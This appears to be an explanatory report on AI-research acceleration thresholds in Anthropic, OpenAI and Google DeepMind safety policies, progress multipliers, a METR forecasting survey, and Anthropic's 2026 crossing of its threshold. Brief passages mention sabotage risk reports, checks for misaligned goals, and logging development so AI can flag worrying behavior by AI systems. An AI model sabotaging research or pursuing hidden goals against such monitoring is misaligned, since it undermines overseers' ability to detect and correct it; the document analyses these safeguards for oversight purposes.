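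Companies especially want to keep figures on algorithmic efficiency from competitors, and Anthropic removed such estimates from METR's assessment. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, possibly for publication as industry-wide totals. In their later paper on intelligence explosions, they want policymakers to consider requiring companies to send standardized reports to both governments and outside auditors.

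## How do developers use multipliers as warning thresholds?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that calls for stronger precautions once AI speeds up AI research by a certain amount. None of the policies uses the progress multiplier itself. Their thresholds refer to overall progress rather than progress in algorithms alone, but where a policy gives a number, we can convert it into a rough multiplier.

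### The current thresholds

Under the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic can meet its threshold in two ways, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to double the pace at which its AI improves, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress at the baseline pace. The doubling has to meet three conditions:

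- The pace is twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

Anthropic doesn't have to measure the doubling before it acts. It meets the threshold if it either observes such a doubling or expects one.

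OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could create unprecedented ways. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies both levels to AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps each of them as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would.

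A model reaches Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it causes a "generational" improvement in OpenAI's models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. For example, OpenAI counts the step from its o1 model to o3 as a generational improvement, and gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for AI research. DeepMind reaches the first when AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, though the framework doesn't give a number for "substantially". It reaches the second when AI can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speedup, which suggests that it hadn't reached the first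 level by then.

All three companies watch both for AI that could replace researchers and for faster progress. OpenAI calls the superhuman agent a leading indicator and the faster progress a lagging one. Testers can find out what a new model can do before anyone has used it long enough to change the pace of research.

### "Two years of progress in one"

Anthropic has defined its threshold in several ways. In March 2025 it separated two capability levels that it had previously combined: fully automating entry-level AI research, and causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning the growth of effective compute. The acceleration counted as dramatic if effective compute grew as much in one year as it had in two average years from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic roughly estimated average growth at 35-fold a year, so the threshold was growth of over 1,000-fold in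 a year (35 × 35).

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress in overall capabilities, and described this as a clarification that didn't significantly change the policy.

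The two readings set very different thresholds, though. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling researchers' productivity makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Doubling the pace of overall progress takes about a fivefold productivity gain by that formula, or about a fortyfold gain by Anthropic's own estimate. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported that spring would have met the threshold only on the productivity reading.

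The July version replaced the fixed 2018–2024 period with the company's expected pace without AI and its fastest earlier pace. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold among the policy changes.

Changing the baseline can change a threshold substantially. Going by Anthropic's capability index, the effective compute of its models used to grow about tenfold a year and now grows about 85-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is nearly twice as fast as tenfold growth, but only 1.25 times as fast as 35-fold growth. Anthropic could therefore be close to doubling its earlier pace and still be far from the old threshold. The 35-fold and tenfold figures come from different methods, so this doesn't prove that the new threshold is easier to meet. But "twice as fast" has a fixed meaning only if a company keeps the same baseline and measures progress the same way.

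### The thresholds on one scale

The table compares the speed thresholds, along with a forecasting question that METR and the Forecasting Research Institute designed.

| Threshold | Overall pace | Compared with | For how long | Must AI be the cause? | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2× | Pace without much AI help, expected and past | No fixed period | Plausibly, for a substantial part | 2.5–3 |
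| OpenAI, Critical | 5× | 2024 | Several months | Yes | 7–9 |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates | No fixed period | Yes | Unknown |
| Forecasting question | 3× | 2018–2024 | Two years | No | 4–5 |

The multipliers apply if AI causes the whole speedup and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. The lower figure in each range is for when algorithms account for two thirds of progress, and the higher figure is for when they account for half.

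Kokotajlo and Lifland give a multiplier of 5 to AI that has taken over all the coding. On their scale, a company would cross Anthropic's threshold before AI reached that stage and OpenAI's after it. By Greenblatt's formula, a company's staff would have to work 5 to 7 times as fast to reach Anthropic's threshold and about 35 to 55 times as fast to reach OpenAI's, though Greenblatt doesn't trust the formula for increases that large.

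*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that a fivefold speedup is too permissive a threshold, given that Anthropic chose twofold. OpenAI could make four years of progress every year without reaching Critical on speed, although it might still reach it by building a superhuman research agent. The paper also objects that nobody could tell when OpenAI had crossed the threshold, because OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement in measurable terms, explain how to compare one release with another, or specify how long "several months" is.

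### How likely is a threefold acceleration?

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to avoid this vagueness in their 2025 pilot survey by asking how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it did from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be six years of growth in two, or three times the earlier pace. If the earlier pace was 35-fold a year, effective compute would have to grow almost two-billion-fold in two years.

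Participants estimated how much compute the old algorithms would have needed to match a new model. They had to assume that a team had about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale. Otherwise, the old methods would look worse than they are, because developers had tuned them for smaller training runs.

The median AI forecasting expert gave the acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups thought that physical compute was unlikely to start growing much faster, and that a speedup would most likely come from improvements in post-training. The question doesn't require AI to cause the acceleration, so one caused by a sudden, large increase in the supply of chips would count.

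The last two-year period that could qualify starts at the beginning of 2027. The pace doesn't have to be constant, so twice the old pace in 2027 and four times the old pace in 2028 would be enough. The participants answered before any of the 2026 evidence appeared, and they might give higher figures today.

The pilot also helps show which tests could warn of an acceleration. Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, because many participants already expected this by 2027. They considered success at month-long, open-ended projects more informative. The pilot's experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. Someone who shares that skepticism would put less weight on the parts of the companies' thresholds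 about replacing researchers.

The two groups disagreed even more about the consequences. The survey covered four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or a doubling of the world's energy consumption in one year. For every event, the experts' median probability was over 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when asked to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. People who agree that a company has crossed its threshold could therefore still disagree about whether that is an emergency.

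### How Anthropic came to cross its threshold

Anthropic spent most of 2026 reporting that it had not crossed its threshold, with less and less confidence:

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| February 10 | Policy page | Claude Opus 4.6 does not cross the threshold for automating entry-level research, but this is becoming harder to rule out |
| August | Public risk report | AI makes research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
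| October 26 | Share-offering document | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| November 2 | First amendment | Anthropic has failed to notice one in time before, and may soon meet the threshold |
| November 9 | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

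The February finding already depended on judgments that Anthropic called more subjective than it would like. Anthropic responded by writing a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. In May METR objected that Anthropic, in its separate February risk report, had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

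The August risk report had a public version and a longer private one, which METR read. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

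METR has a point, because a reader of the public version might have imagined a speedup of 1.3 or 1.5, which would have left Anthropic plenty of time to prepare. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

In its review, published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers who worked on the question leaned toward thinking they had not.

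The next day Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence, argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later Anthropic reached the same conclusion, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The second amendment can therefore be consistent with the Mythos 5.2 system card, which assesses only one model.

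Anthropic disclosed this in a document for investors. Two days later, Zinner looked for a separate announcement in the company's newsroom and on its policy page and found none. US securities law penalizes companies that mislead investors about important risks, which may be why the clearest statement appeared first in the investor document.

### What changes after a company crosses

Anthropic's policy includes plans for this situation. The company wants to record all critical AI development activity and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behavior by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks for misaligned goals. It wants its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than all participants in its established bug-bounty programs combined. None of these plans would limit the pace of research. The policy also recommends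 more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

OpenAI's commitments are stricter on paper. It won't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to use.

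Anthropic has since adopted a precaution that doesn't depend on measuring acceleration. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described the company's voluntary steps. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

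The effect of a waiting period depends on how much better the new model is, because researchers can keep using the old one in the meantime. Suppose a new model would raise the progress multiplier from 2 to 2.2. If the company waits 14 days, it loses 2.8 human-only days of research, which it can make up in little more than a day with the new model. A 90-day wait would take about eight days to make up. If the multiplier would instead jump from 5 to 25, even the 14-day wait would take about 11 days to make up. A waiting period therefore slows research only a little while models improve gradually, and slows it most after a sudden leap, when people would most want time to examine the new model.

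### Are speed thresholds a good idea?

The main argument for multiplier thresholds is that they target the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. A test of a single model's skills can miss this. A superhuman coder, for example, could speed up algorithmic progress severalfold without being able to replace a company's researchers. A threshold for the overall pace of progress would catch that speedup, as well as one from many weaker models working together.

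The pace itself also matters for safety. If a company needs six months to develop and test a safeguard and the pace doubles, its models make a year's worth of progress in that time, so the safeguard may be out of date when it is ready.

The most serious practical problem is that a change of pace takes time to detect. OpenAI's threshold has a built-in delay because the fivefold pace has to last for several months. Before reaching Critical in this way, OpenAI would make 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace if "several" means three months, or two and a half years of progress if it means six. The superhuman research agent is supposed to provide an earlier warning, but a company could reach a fivefold pace without such an agent.

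Anthropic avoids the delay by acting on what it expects, so it probably announced the crossing sooner than it would have from measurements alone. But outsiders can't check its expectations, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models during its assessment, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from describing them.

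It is also hard to tell whether AI caused a speedup. Anthropic's policy seems to make this easier, because automation only has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration would clearly meet this standard, and Tadepalli's estimate of less than half might.

However, the policy also compares the pace with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and that comparison depends heavily on how much of the increase AI caused. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress is only 1.67 times as fast as it would be without AI. On METR's central estimates, Anthropic's pace would have doubled but would be less than twice what it would be without AI, unless progress would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic therefore has considerable room for judgment when it decides whether it has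 crossed the threshold.

The developer making that decision also has a stake in the answer. A company about to sell shares might want to emphasize fast progress to attract investors, or play down a safety threshold to avoid attention from regulators. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that companies supply most of the public information about the risks of their AI, and that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. According to the critic of OpenAI's threshold, self-improvement was the only tracked risk in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside evaluator had examined.

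That critic wants OpenAI to halt development when AI can complete, half the time, tasks that take people two months, as measured by an independent body. This would be easier to verify than a "generational improvement", and it fits the pilot participants' view that long projects are the more informative test. But creating enough two-month tasks and having people complete them for comparison would be slow and expensive. The test would also measure what AI can do rather than how much it speeds up research, so a company's research could speed up severalfold before its models passed.

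An independent body could instead judge whether a developer has crossed a speed threshold. METR came close to doing this for Anthropic, with about eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. But it published its review in November, sixteen weeks after the date of the models it assessed. If Anthropic was moving twice as fast as before, its AI improved as much in those sixteen weeks as it once did in about seven months.
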